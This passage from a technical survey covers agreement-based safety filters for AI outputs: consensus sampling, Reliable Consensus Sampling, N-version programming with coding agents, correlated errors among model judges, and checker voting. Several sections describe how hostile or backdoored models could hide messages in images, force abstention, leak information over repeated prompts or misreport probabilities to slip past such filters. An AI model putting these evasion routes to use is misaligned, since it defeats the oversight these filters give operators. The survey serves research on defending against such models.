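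Models are likely to disagree much more often about real traffic rules than about short commands. Saha and colleagues had two models, each at two temperatures, translate robot instructions averaging nine words and sections of Virginia's driving law averaging 273 words into formulas. All four formulas were equivalent for 86.7% of the instructions but only 25.0% of the legal sections. If a controller had to satisfy every reading of a long law, mistaken readings could add so many restrictions that no controller could meet them all. The vehicle experiment barely tests this risk because its instructions are short.

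Their own system, NEUROSTAR, uses disagreements to revise the formulas. It finds a sequence of events that some formulas permit and others forbid, queries a language model on whether the text allows it, and returns the answer to the generators. Fushimi and colleagues propose showing the user the paths that follow from each reading. In their example, the user would see one route through A and one around it, and could choose before the vehicle moved.

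## Consensus sampling: outputs that several models could have produced

In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) describe a filter that takes an output from one model and calculates how likely the other models were to produce it. They compare probabilities because two emails or pictures can't be joined with "and", the way several formulas can be joined to constrain a vehicle's path. Looking for identical outputs doesn't help much either, since two models will almost never write the same long email word for word.

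A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a text gives the probability that the model would write exactly that text. In a talk of the same title, Kalai (2025) pointed out that people, by contrast, can't look at a picture of a cat and say how likely they were to draw exactly that cat.

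The method is meant for harms that inspecting the output may not reveal, such as a message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture or a vulnerability planted in working code. A well-behaved model should almost never produce these by accident, so if one model gives such an output a high probability, the others should give it a tiny one.

### Drawing, comparing and accepting

The operator has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The operator also sets a maximum number of rounds, R. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

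1. It picks one of the k models at random and draws an output from it.
2. It calculates the probability that each of the k models gives to that output.
3. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.

If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

Suppose there are only three possible outputs, a, b and c, and c is unsafe. The operator has three models and sets s = 2:

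| | a | b | c (unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Model 3 (hostile) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of all three (chance of drawing it) | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0.4 |
| Average of the two smallest | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Chance of acceptance once drawn | 75% | 56% | 25% |

The algorithm draws c with probability 0.4 and then accepts it with probability 0.25, so one round outputs c with probability 0.1. It outputs a with probability 0.25 and b with probability 0.15. The total is 0.5, so a round has a 0.5 probability of ending without an output. With up to three rounds, the probability of outputting c is 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.175, and the probability of abstaining is 0.5³ = 0.125.

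| | Safe output | Unsafe output | Abstention | Share of outputs that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random model | 60% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 40% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 70% | 17.5% | 12.5% | 20% |

Extra rounds raise both coverage and joint risk but leave selective risk at 20%, because every round has the same chances of producing a, b and c.

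### The two guarantees

The algorithm draws an output with probability equal to the average of the probabilities that all k models assign to it. Step 3 divides by the same average, so the two cancel, and one round produces any given output with probability equal to the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to it. Summing these averages over all possible outputs gives Z, the chance that a round succeeds. The rounds are independent, so the algorithm abstains with probability exactly (1 − Z)^R.

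Whichever outputs count as unsafe, the chance that one round produces one of them is at most the average risk of the s safest models. This is because, for each output, the average of the s smallest probabilities can't exceed the average over any particular s models, including the s safest. Summing over the unsafe outputs gives the bound. With R rounds, the total risk is at most R times that average. In the example, the two safest models have an average risk of 0.1, so the bound is 0.1 for one round and 0.3 for three. The actual risk is 0.1 for one round and 0.175 for three.

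This argument works for every set of outputs, so nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance. But a limit of R times the safe models' risk is useful only if that risk is very small. Kalai gives the example of a model that attackers can manipulate 5% of the time, where a factor of 10 raises the limit to 50% and makes the guarantee useless. If safe models produce a hidden message once in a trillion outputs, the same factor limits the risk to one in a hundred billion.

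As with conformal risk control, the guarantee limits joint risk. Selective risk can be as high as the safest models' average risk divided by Z. Kalai and colleagues also prove that any other way of combining the same probabilities that abstains less often has a higher worst-case risk relative to the safe models.

### Overlap between the safe models

Z depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap of a group of models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smallest probability that any model in the group gives to that output. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that share no outputs. Models 1 and 2 have an overlap of 0.5 + 0.3 + 0, or 0.8.

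If two of three models are safe, Z is at least half the overlap between the safe two. Only the hostile model can give an output a lower probability than both safe models do. The second-smallest probability is therefore at least the smaller of the two safe ones, and it makes up at least half of the total in step 3. If the overlap is 0.2, Z is at least 0.1 and the probability of abstaining is at most 0.9^R. Getting this bound below 10% takes 22 rounds, and the risk guarantee is then 22 times the safe models' average risk.

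On long texts, the overlap between two models can be far below 0.2, even when both are harmless. Suppose the models often choose between two equally good words, and one picks the first word 60% of the time while the other picks it 40%. Their overlap on a single choice is 0.8. If the choices are independent, the overlap falls to about 0.044 after 100 choices and below 0.00001 after 500.

Kalai and colleagues note that real models may do better than this, since a model that starts with one style of punctuation tends to keep to it. Short, constrained outputs, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula, leave less room for such differences. To increase overlap in longer outputs, they suggest letting a small, trusted model write the text while larger models only supply brief hints or check the result. They also describe a version that accepts outputs up to 2^L times as readily, but it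 raises the guaranteed limit on risk by a factor of 2^L.

The method comes from work on copyright. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) splits the training data in two, so that each protected work is in only one half, and trains a model on each half. It then samples each output in proportion to the smaller of the probabilities the two models give it. If each model recites a different memorized work half the time and they otherwise behave identically, the combination recites neither. The combination never abstains, but its chance of copying a work can be as high as the chance for a model that never saw the work, divided by the overlap between the two models' distributions. A more practical version redraws until it finds an acceptable output, which can take a very long time when the overlap is small.

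### Two tests with hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues first tested the algorithm on strings of 64 random bits. One safe source produced every string with equal probability, and the other produced ones slightly more often than zeros. An unsafe source fixed 1 to 16 bits to encode a secret message. The algorithm suppressed longer messages more strongly, and it abstained less often when allowed more rounds.

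If we treat both safe sources in this set-up as perfectly random, a 16-bit message appears in a third of the outputs from a source picked at random, but in only 0.003% of those that consensus sampling returns. For a 4-bit message, the figures are 37.5% and 11.8%. A 1-bit message appears in two thirds of outputs with either method, because safe sources also produce it half the time by chance.

The second test used 30 short prompts and Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images. Two sources were ordinary, and the third hid a made-up card number in its pictures, which looked normal. The algorithm used s = 2. The last column shows what the formula predicts for this set-up:

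| Rounds (R) | Unsafe images returned | Abstention | 95% interval for abstention | Predicted abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 30 | 37% | 20–56% | 50% |
| 2 | 0 of 30 | 23% | 10–42% | 25% |
| 3 | 0 of 30 | 10% | 2–27% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0 of 30 | 0% | 0–12% | 6.25% |

With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could also be as high as 12%, although the theory implies that it is close to zero. The abstention rate observed at four rounds was probably a little lower than the true rate. If the true rate is 6.25%, a run of 30 prompts would have no abstentions about one time in seven.

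The test also avoided the method's main difficulty. Both ordinary sources were the same model with the same prompt, so they overlapped completely. The hostile source put all its probability on a single image, which made it easy to reject. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check rather than a benchmark.

### Short labels and free text

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, provide a harder test. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B to label short requests by what the user wanted. They also trained some copies on harmful medical advice and others on sound advice, then ran consensus sampling on groups of four with up to 20 rounds:

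| Harmful and sound models | s | Requests that received a label | Medical questions answered | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 326 of 360 | 2 of 80 | 0 |
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 321 of 360 | 1 of 80 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 1 | 325 of 360 | 1 of 80 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 360 of 360 | 78 of 80 | 1 |

With s = 1, the filter labelled about 90% of the requests but answered almost none of the medical questions. In another test, with six models and shorter answers, the filter answered 89 of 320 medical questions, and two of those answers were harmful.

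Raising s to 3 restored nearly all the answers. Judging by each model's separate results, a model picked at random from that group would have given harmful advice about 15% of the time, while the filter did so in one answer in 80. The guarantee doesn't explain this low rate, because it only limits the filter's rate of harmful advice to 20 times the average for the three sound models. That average was about 4%, which puts the limit at over 80%. Setting s to 3 also requires knowing that at least three models are sound, which would be false in the group with three harmful models.

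A small difference between models can prevent them from agreeing on any output. Narang and colleagues trained two models to end every answer with a joke but to begin it with different words, "Eagle:" and "Topaz:". The filter abstained on all 64 requests because each model assigned almost no probability to an answer that began with the other's word.

Their own method compares the models at every token instead. In its simplest form, it gives each possible next token the lowest probability that any model gives it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the test with the two opening words, this removed both words and kept the joke in 305 of 320 answers. For the group with three harmful models, it answered every medical question and gave harmful advice in 13 of 80 cases. Another version, which falls back on the original model's probabilities when the fine-tuned models disagree, reduced the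 number of harmful cases to 3.

The guarantee for whole outputs doesn't carry over usefully to token-by-token sampling, because rescaling can increase the risk at every token. If the overlap is 0.9 at each of 100 tokens, the bound on the risk grows by a factor of almost 38,000.

### What the method discards or doesn't cover

Consensus sampling rejects good outputs that only one model would have produced. If one model finds an ingenious proof and the others give it zero probability, the algorithm can't return it unless s equals k. Kalai and colleagues accept this as unavoidable, since the model that found the proof might be malicious. They compare this risk to the case of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards agency NIST adopted. It looked well designed, but years later it emerged that the National Security Agency had planted a back door in it.

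Like other filters based on agreement, the method can't catch harms that all the models share, such as a vulnerability they all tend to write. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), unanimous answers from four models were right only 77% and 70% of the time on two difficult benchmarks.

The guarantee also applies to one prompt at a time, so risk adds up over repeated use. For hidden messages, Kalai and colleagues show that the process is equivalent to drawing R outputs from the safe models and letting the hostile models influence only which one the system returns, or whether it abstains. This leaves R + 1 options, so an output can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits of extra information. With four rounds, the limit is about 2.3 bits, far less than the 67-bit card number in the image test. But the bound doesn't rule out leaking that number over 29 outputs. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) finds the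 same gap in the related copyright guarantee, which doesn't cover a user who sends many prompts.

Finally, the operator needs accurate probabilities from the models. Many commercial services don't provide them, and the proof doesn't cover a hostile model that could misreport its probabilities.

### Forced abstention

A single hostile model that can't get an unsafe output accepted may still be able to stop the system from answering. If the operator in the example sets s to 1, the algorithm uses only the smallest probability for each output. Model 3 gives zero to a and b, and Model 1 gives zero to c. Z is then zero, so the system abstains on every request, although the risk guarantee still holds.

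In general, s or more hostile models can force complete abstention, so s must be larger than the number of hostile models to prevent this. For the risk guarantee to be useful, s must also be no larger than the number of safe models. Both conditions can hold only if most of the models are safe.

Even then, a hostile minority can reduce coverage. If Model 3 had copied Model 1, Z would have been 0.9 and the system would have abstained on 0.1% of requests after three rounds. By giving all its probability to c, Model 3 raises that rate to 12.5%. It could also behave normally on most prompts and disagree only on certain subjects, which would barely change the overall abstention rate. The operator would struggle to recognize the attack, because harmless differences in wording also cause abstention.

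Retrying after an abstention is the same as allowing more rounds, so each retry weakens the risk guarantee. If the operator instead sends the request to a single model, the guarantee no longer covers it, and an attacker who can force abstentions can choose which requests lose the guarantee.

### An answer to every request

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling (RCS), which never abstains. It runs the same R rounds but stores every rejected output. If all rounds fail, it shortlists up to s of the stored outputs, choosing those that had the highest chances of acceptance. It then adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models gave each shortlisted output and returns the one with the largest total.

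With a single round, RCS returns its only draw whether or not that draw is accepted. It therefore behaves exactly like a model picked at random, and in the worked example it outputs c 40% of the time.

With three rounds, RCS uses its fallback 12.5% of the time. Each rejected draw is c with probability 0.6. If at least two of the three are c, c makes the shortlist of two and is chosen, because Model 3 gives it probability 1, which is higher than the highest probability for a or b, 0.5. This happens 64.8% of the time, so the answers the fallback adds are less safe than those of a random model. The overall probability of an unsafe output rises from 17.5% to 25.6%.

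The paper's own bound shows where the risk comes from:

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × (risk of the fallback's answer).

The paper treats the last term as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks as R grows. But it shrinks slowly when overlap is small, and if Z is 0.001, (1 − Z)^R is still about 0.90 after 100 rounds. With the same values, if safe models produce a hidden message once in a trillion outputs, ordinary consensus sampling keeps the risk below one in ten billion, whereas the bound for RCS could be as high as 90%, depending on how often its fallback picks an unsafe output.

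The paper tested both methods in simulations, with hostile models that it created by altering the output probabilities of real ones. It reports that RCS raised the "safe rate" from 12.6% to 77.4% on average. This rate is the share of requests for which a safe model produced the final answer, so it counts every abstention as a failure. Separating abstentions from answers by unsafe models gives a different picture:

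| Setting | Method | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | Abstention | Unsafe models' share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under half the models unsafe | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% | 27.7% |
| | RCS | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Half unsafe | Consensus sampling | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% | 42.4% |
| | RCS | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% | 91.5% |
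| | RCS | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% | 32.1% |

RCS returned an answer from an unsafe model about twice as often in the first and last settings, but such answers were a smaller share of everything it returned.

Neither comparison measures harm directly. An unsafe model can produce a harmless answer, and consensus sampling accepts its outputs when enough other models could have produced them. The results also depend on how the simulated models misbehave. RCS would probably do worse if a hostile model gave all its probability to one unsafe output, as Model 3 does.

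*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* also describes a compromise that flips a coin after R failed rounds to decide whether to abstain or use the fallback. Another addition removes models from later rounds on similar tasks if they gave the highest probability to an output that turned out to be unsafe. In the simulations, it identified unsafe models with about 90% accuracy. But it works only if someone discovers that the output was unsafe, which may never happen with the hidden harms that consensus sampling was designed to prevent.

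## Independently generated programs that fail on the same inputs

Programs are easier to compare than the free text that consensus sampling handles. Even if two programs share no code, an engineer can run both on the same input and check whether the outputs match.

In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams write programs from one specification without consulting each other, and the programs then run side by side. The system can take a majority vote, which lets it continue when two correct programs outvote a faulty one, or it can stop when the outputs differ.

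*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems that compare the outputs of two programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and if their outputs stayed too far apart, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for its signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red when they disagreed. Both systems require unanimity and have a safe fallback. Under this rule, a wrong answer gets through only if every program gives it, whereas a majority vote among three programs also lets through a wrong answer that two of them share.

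### Twenty-seven student programs

Both designs depend on programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program takes simulated radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Every program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

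Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. If the programs failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would fail together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results at limited precision. More than one student handled only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a line, 0 and 180 degrees. Each shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, and the student with the most real-time programming experience made several of them.

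Knight and Leveson concluded that an N-version system may be less reliable than the theory predicts, and advised against using the method in life-critical systems until more evidence was available. They did not conclude that it never works. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they complain that some of the method's proponents misdescribed their work.

### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

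Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026). They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on one million random inputs.

This time 27 programs never failed. Two or more of the others failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently. Most of those 115 come from one poor program, which failed 10,469 times and so would often have failed alongside others by chance. The 13 Pascal programs alone had 419 shared failures, compared with about three expected under independence.

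Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took each group's majority vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group, and 11,844 groups had no failures.

Voting reduced failures by a factor of three, but could have reduced them by a factor of more than a thousand if the programs had failed independently. The 115 predicted coincidences are spread over 1,128 pairs of programs, or about 0.1 per pair. A group of three contains three pairs, so with independent failures it would lose about 0.3 votes in a million.

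Of the 11,844 groups without failures, 10,296 had at least two programs out of three that never failed individually, so the group could not lose a vote. Of the other 7,000 groups, 1,548 had no failures. The remaining 5,452 averaged 416 failures each, and none had more than 419, because voting removed the scattered errors but few of the failures from one large shared fault.

That fault was in two conditions that ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but the smallest circle containing them has a radius of 5, so these programs would say that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6. The mistake appeared in all three languages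 and across several agent systems. For two other conditions, the failures came from a specification that allowed different ways of measuring an angle, and from small rounding differences.

A unanimity rule would have done much better with the same programs. All but 1,330 of the groups contain a program that never failed in the tests, so those groups could not have agreed on a wrong answer. The rule would also have lost little coverage. On average, the three programs in a group fail 1,162 times between them, so they disagree on at most 1,162 inputs in a million, and coverage is at least 99.88%. An anti-missile system might still need an answer on the remaining inputs.

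### Which kinds of diversity helped

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues examined programs that twelve models wrote in five programming languages for 224 contest problems. They used three prompting strategies: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests.

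If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, they should share F₁F₂/T failures on average. The study's measure of dependence is the observed number of shared failures minus this expected number, divided by the standard deviation under independence. Independent programs would score zero on average. If two programs fail three and four of ten tests, the expected number is 1.2, so sharing three failures gives a score of 2.4.

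Each problem had ten ordinary tests, and the average score on them was 2.04. With ten tests, programs that fail on exactly the same ones score 3, so 2.04 corresponds to a correlation of 0.68. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, the average was 3.39. Part of that increase is due to there being about twice as many edge-case tests, since the score grows with the number of tests even if the correlation stays the same.

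Nogueira and colleagues also calculated how much of the improvement available under independence a majority vote achieved. For groups of three programs, the shares were:

| What the programs have in common or vary | Same for all three | At least two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompting strategy | 41% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most, mixing languages helped somewhat, and changing the prompt barely mattered. The best pairing, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59%.

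The absolute gains were modest. The share of problems solved without any error rose from 88% with a single program to 90% with three and 91% with five. GPT-OSS alone reached 98%, and no mixture of models beat it, so a developer would have gained more by choosing the best model than by having several programs vote. The study did not include the largest models available at the time.

The researchers also read roughly 650 faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same conceptual mistake of looking only at totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its values were arranged. This would be less of a problem for a unanimity rule than for someone hoping for independent reasoning, because the filter still abstains when a shared misconception produces different outputs.

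### From failing together to agreeing on a wrong answer

Counts of shared failures can overstate the danger to a filter that compares outputs, because models that fail on the same input may give different wrong answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but they all gave the same wrong answer on only 29 of them.

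The nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them. Answering only when all nine agreed would have given a coverage of 31.9% and a selective risk of 9.1%, while a majority vote was wrong on 28.0% of all pairs. Requiring unanimity clearly reduces errors here, but by less than it would have if the judges had erred independently, in which case their unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time.

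Wrong answers match more often when there are fewer possible answers. On the multiple-choice test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. When a filter can only approve or reject, two models that are both wrong about an item always agree.

Suppose, then, that each of three generators wrongly approves 10% of bad items, as in the expense example, but that 4% of bad items fool all three. To reach 10% overall, each must approve 6.25% of the remaining 96%. If those errors are independent, unanimity approves

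4% + 96% × 0.0625³ = 4.02%

of bad items, about forty times the 0.1% that full independence implies. Other rules give:

| Rule | Bad items approved if errors are independent | Bad items approved if 4% fool every generator |
|---|---|---|
| One generator | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 5.08% |
| All three | 0.1% | 4.02% |
| All five | 0.001% | 4.00% |

A fourth or fifth generator removes almost nothing, because unanimity can't go below 4%. It can still veto good items, so recall keeps falling.

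The 4% is a plausible figure. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models accept the same false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In the example, two generators both approve 4.4% of bad items, which gives a correlation of 0.375. The average among Kohli's nine judges was 0.391. With three or more generators, however, a designer has to measure how often all of them err together. The same pairwise correlations are compatible with any share from zero to 4.4% for all three.

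Choosing models from different developers may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, partly by training simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, perhaps because a model that makes different errors from its partner can also make more of them.

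The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models share fewer failures with other models. Nogueira and colleagues found that they did on contest programs, whereas *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found, mainly on standard question sets, that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Because the tasks differed, a designer can't assume that either result holds for a new task.

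A designer can find some shared errors without labelled examples. Gorbett and colleagues asked two models to judge both a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The check misses shared errors when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. After the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes, the check exposed 30% to 78% of the errors shared by the models' written answers.

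Shared errors can also come from the system around the models. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four models search 15,600 annual reports of US companies for numerical limits in debt contracts, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Separate models then read a sample of the reports in full. They found a limit in about 5% of the reports where all four models had found none. Gun traced all 16 misses in the sample to rules that the four models shared, such as which passages they received and which clauses the prompt asked for. Adding more models under the same rules would not have caught these misses.

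When Gun changed one rule so that contracts attached to the reports also counted, the share of reports in which each model found a limit rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. The level of agreement did not reveal the problem, because comparing outputs with each other cannot expose an error they all contain.

### Majority and unanimity on the same proofs

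Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, compared the two rules directly. Three inexpensive open models graded 1,000 proofs of olympiad problems, with a correct solution to refer to. Human experts had passed 341 of them, meaning that they gave at least six points out of seven. The counts below follow from the reported rates:

| Rule | Right passes | Wrong passes | Precision | Recall |
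|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 277 | 63 | 0.815 | 0.812 |
| Two of three pass | 311 | 107 | 0.744 | 0.912 |
| All three pass | 265 | 45 | 0.855 | 0.777 |

Requiring unanimity instead of a majority raised precision by 0.111 and lowered recall by 0.135. It prevented 62 wrong passes and lost 46 right ones, a far better rate than the 65 to one in the expense example, mainly because the majority here made so many mistakes. Compared with the best single judge, unanimity prevented 18 wrong passes and lost 12 right ones.

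The judges were far from independent. If they had been, their individual error rates imply that all three would have passed about three bad proofs, but they passed 45. The third judge, Gemma-4-31B, added almost nothing because it rarely rejected a proof. Under the same rule, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone reached a different decision from the full panel on only one of the thousand proofs.

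The scoring scale explains much of the overlap. The judges could award only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and 32 of the 45 bad proofs had received a 4 or 5 from the human graders. A judge that found such a proof mostly right had to round it down to 1 or up to 6, and 6 is a pass. The human grades are also disputable. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 regrade 25 of the 45 proofs without showing it any earlier grade, and it agreed with the three judges on ten.

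Grayzel noticed the advantage of unanimity while analysing the data, so he checked it on the 600 proofs that he had not used for exploration, and then on a second benchmark, ProofBench:

| Proofs | Change in precision, majority to unanimity | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark (1,000) | +0.111 | −0.135 |
| Held-out part (600) | +0.085 | −0.140 |
| ProofBench (435) | +0.101 | −0.234 |

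Each test showed the same trade-off, but on ProofBench recall fell much more for the same kind of gain. The judge that had been best was the worst there, rejecting 39% of the good proofs by itself. Grayzel had predicted that unanimity would agree with the human decisions most often on the held-out proofs, but it only tied with the majority vote. He recommends unanimity where a wrong pass would have serious consequences.

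Results for code review are similar. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, formed every possible panel from six open models and had each panel judge 492 database queries. When approval had to be unanimous, larger panels approved fewer wrong queries but also fewer correct ones. Results for panels of the same size varied widely depending on their members.

### Adding checkers until failures vanish

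An operator whose three checkers still let errors through could add more. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, claim that this can make failures arbitrarily rare. In their system, one model generates an output and n copies of a checking model vote on it. If at least k approve, the system returns the output. Otherwise it generates a new one and repeats the vote. They prove that, with suitable values of n and k, the failure rate falls exponentially as the cost of running the system rises.

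The proof assumes that the checkers vote independently on any given output. This is reasonable, since they are separate random runs of one model reading the same text. But they can still make mistakes on the same outputs, because they all have the same approval rate for a given output, and that rate may be high for a persuasive bad answer. Adding checkers only gives a more precise estimate of that rate.

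The proof therefore needs a second assumption, that the output with the highest approval rate of all is safe. Suppose the generator produces a good output half the time, which each checker approves with probability 90%, and a bad one otherwise. If every checker must approve, the share of returned outputs that are bad is:

| Checkers | Bad output has a 80% approval rate | Bad output has a 95% approval rate |
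|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 51% |
| 10 | 24% | 63% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 94% |

When the assumption fails, every extra checker makes the system worse. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee that the assumption holds when the number of possible outputs is enormous.

The researchers tested the system on two tasks, using six checkers and a threshold of four. In one, a user pressed GPT-4o-mini to accept a wrong answer to a maths problem, and checking reduced the share of wrong final answers from 62% to 15.6%. In the other, an attacker tried to extract a password from a customer-service bot, and checking reduced leaks from 22% to 3.2%. Both results were close to what the researchers had predicted from 100 and 50 sample responses.

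From the same samples, they estimate that reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion on the maths problem would cost about 50 times as much as an unchecked answer, if all bad answers have the same approval rate. If each answer can have its own rate, the estimate rises to 109 times for the maths problem, and from 41 to 160 times for the password.

Samples of this size can't support such a figure. A kind of leak that makes up 1% of responses has a 60% chance of not appearing among 50 of them. If every checker misses it, adding more checkers can't bring the failure rate below 1%. Butler and Finelli made a similar objection to N-version programming in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that at extremely low failure rates, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

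The proof relies on every output except the most approved one becoming vanishingly rare, including all the other safe outputs. In the limit, the system always answers a given prompt with the same text. It also never abstains, even when the generator has no good answer, because it keeps generating until an output passes.

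## Rules that are dropped or never formalized

If three models disagree about whether a policy contains a rule, the filter may drop the rule and then approve cases with no sign that anything is missing. A proof that three checkers disagree about, by contrast, is still there for a person to read. Dropped rules make rule coverage hard to measure from the outside, but a few projects from 2026 publish enough detail to estimate it.

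### Four model families and 68 medical datasets

Paukstys (2026), in *A Multi-Analyst LLM Pipeline for Auditable Rule Discovery*, gave the documentation of 68 public medical datasets to commercial language models from four families. The aim was to find detection rules for a bedside monitor that tracks patients at night by radar, WiFi signals, heat and sound. One such rule detects a short period of stillness after a burst of movement, which can follow a seizure.

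The four models each listed the most important candidate rules for each dataset, producing 695 candidates in total. Of these, 256 (36.8%) appeared on all four models' lists, 211 (30.4%) on three, 110 (15.8%) on two, and 118 (17.0%) on only one.

Paukstys didn't require agreement. Removing duplicates left 649 rules, one of which belonged to two categories, for a total of 650 entries. The table shows what a unanimity rule would have done to them:

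| Category | Entries | All four models | Lost under unanimity | Share lost | Only one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac | 325 | 133 | 192 | 59.1% | 12.3% |
| Respiratory | 82 | 28 | 54 | 65.9% | 17.1% |
| Seizure | 68 | 24 | 44 | 64.7% | 29.4% |
| Movement | 51 | 16 | 35 | 68.6% | 21.6% |
| Autonomic | 38 | 11 | 27 | 71.1% | 15.8% |
| Sleep | 35 | 12 | 23 | 65.7% | 22.9% |
| Screening | 23 | 6 | 17 | 73.9% | 13.0% |
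| Thermal | 14 | 6 | 8 | 57.1% | 14.3% |
| Composite | 8 | 0 | 8 | 100% | 87.5% |
| Audio | 6 | 2 | 4 | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| All | 650 | 238 | 412 | 63.4% | 17.2% |

Requiring all the models to agree would have removed nearly two thirds of the library. It would have removed a slightly larger share of seizure rules than of cardiac ones, a difference that chance could explain. Seizure rules were more than twice as likely to come from a single model, but unanimity would also have removed the 107 cardiac rules that were missing from just one model's list. Requiring only two models to agree would have affected the two groups less evenly, removing 29% of the seizure rules and 12% of the cardiac ones.

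A model that lists only the most important rules may omit one it would have accepted if asked directly. Some of the disagreement between lists is therefore probably about priority, but intersecting them counts every omission as a rejection.

Paukstys reports that agreement didn't predict which rules stayed in the library. The retention rate was 93.0% for rules that all four models had listed, 93.4% for three, 93.6% for two and 94.9% for one. The step from 695 candidates to 649 rules only removed duplicates, so the similar rates mean that a rule from one model was about as likely to be a duplicate as a rule from four. The rates don't measure whether a rule can detect a seizure.

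The later steps were stricter. An automatic check flagged 51 rules with implausible thresholds. After rules were merged across datasets, 436 remained, and one human reviewer assessed them. Only 94 qualified for the first round of development, which was limited to rules that use the monitor's own sensors and need no long-term data about each patient. Paukstys doesn't break these 94 down by agreement, so readers can't tell how many requiring unanimity would have removed.

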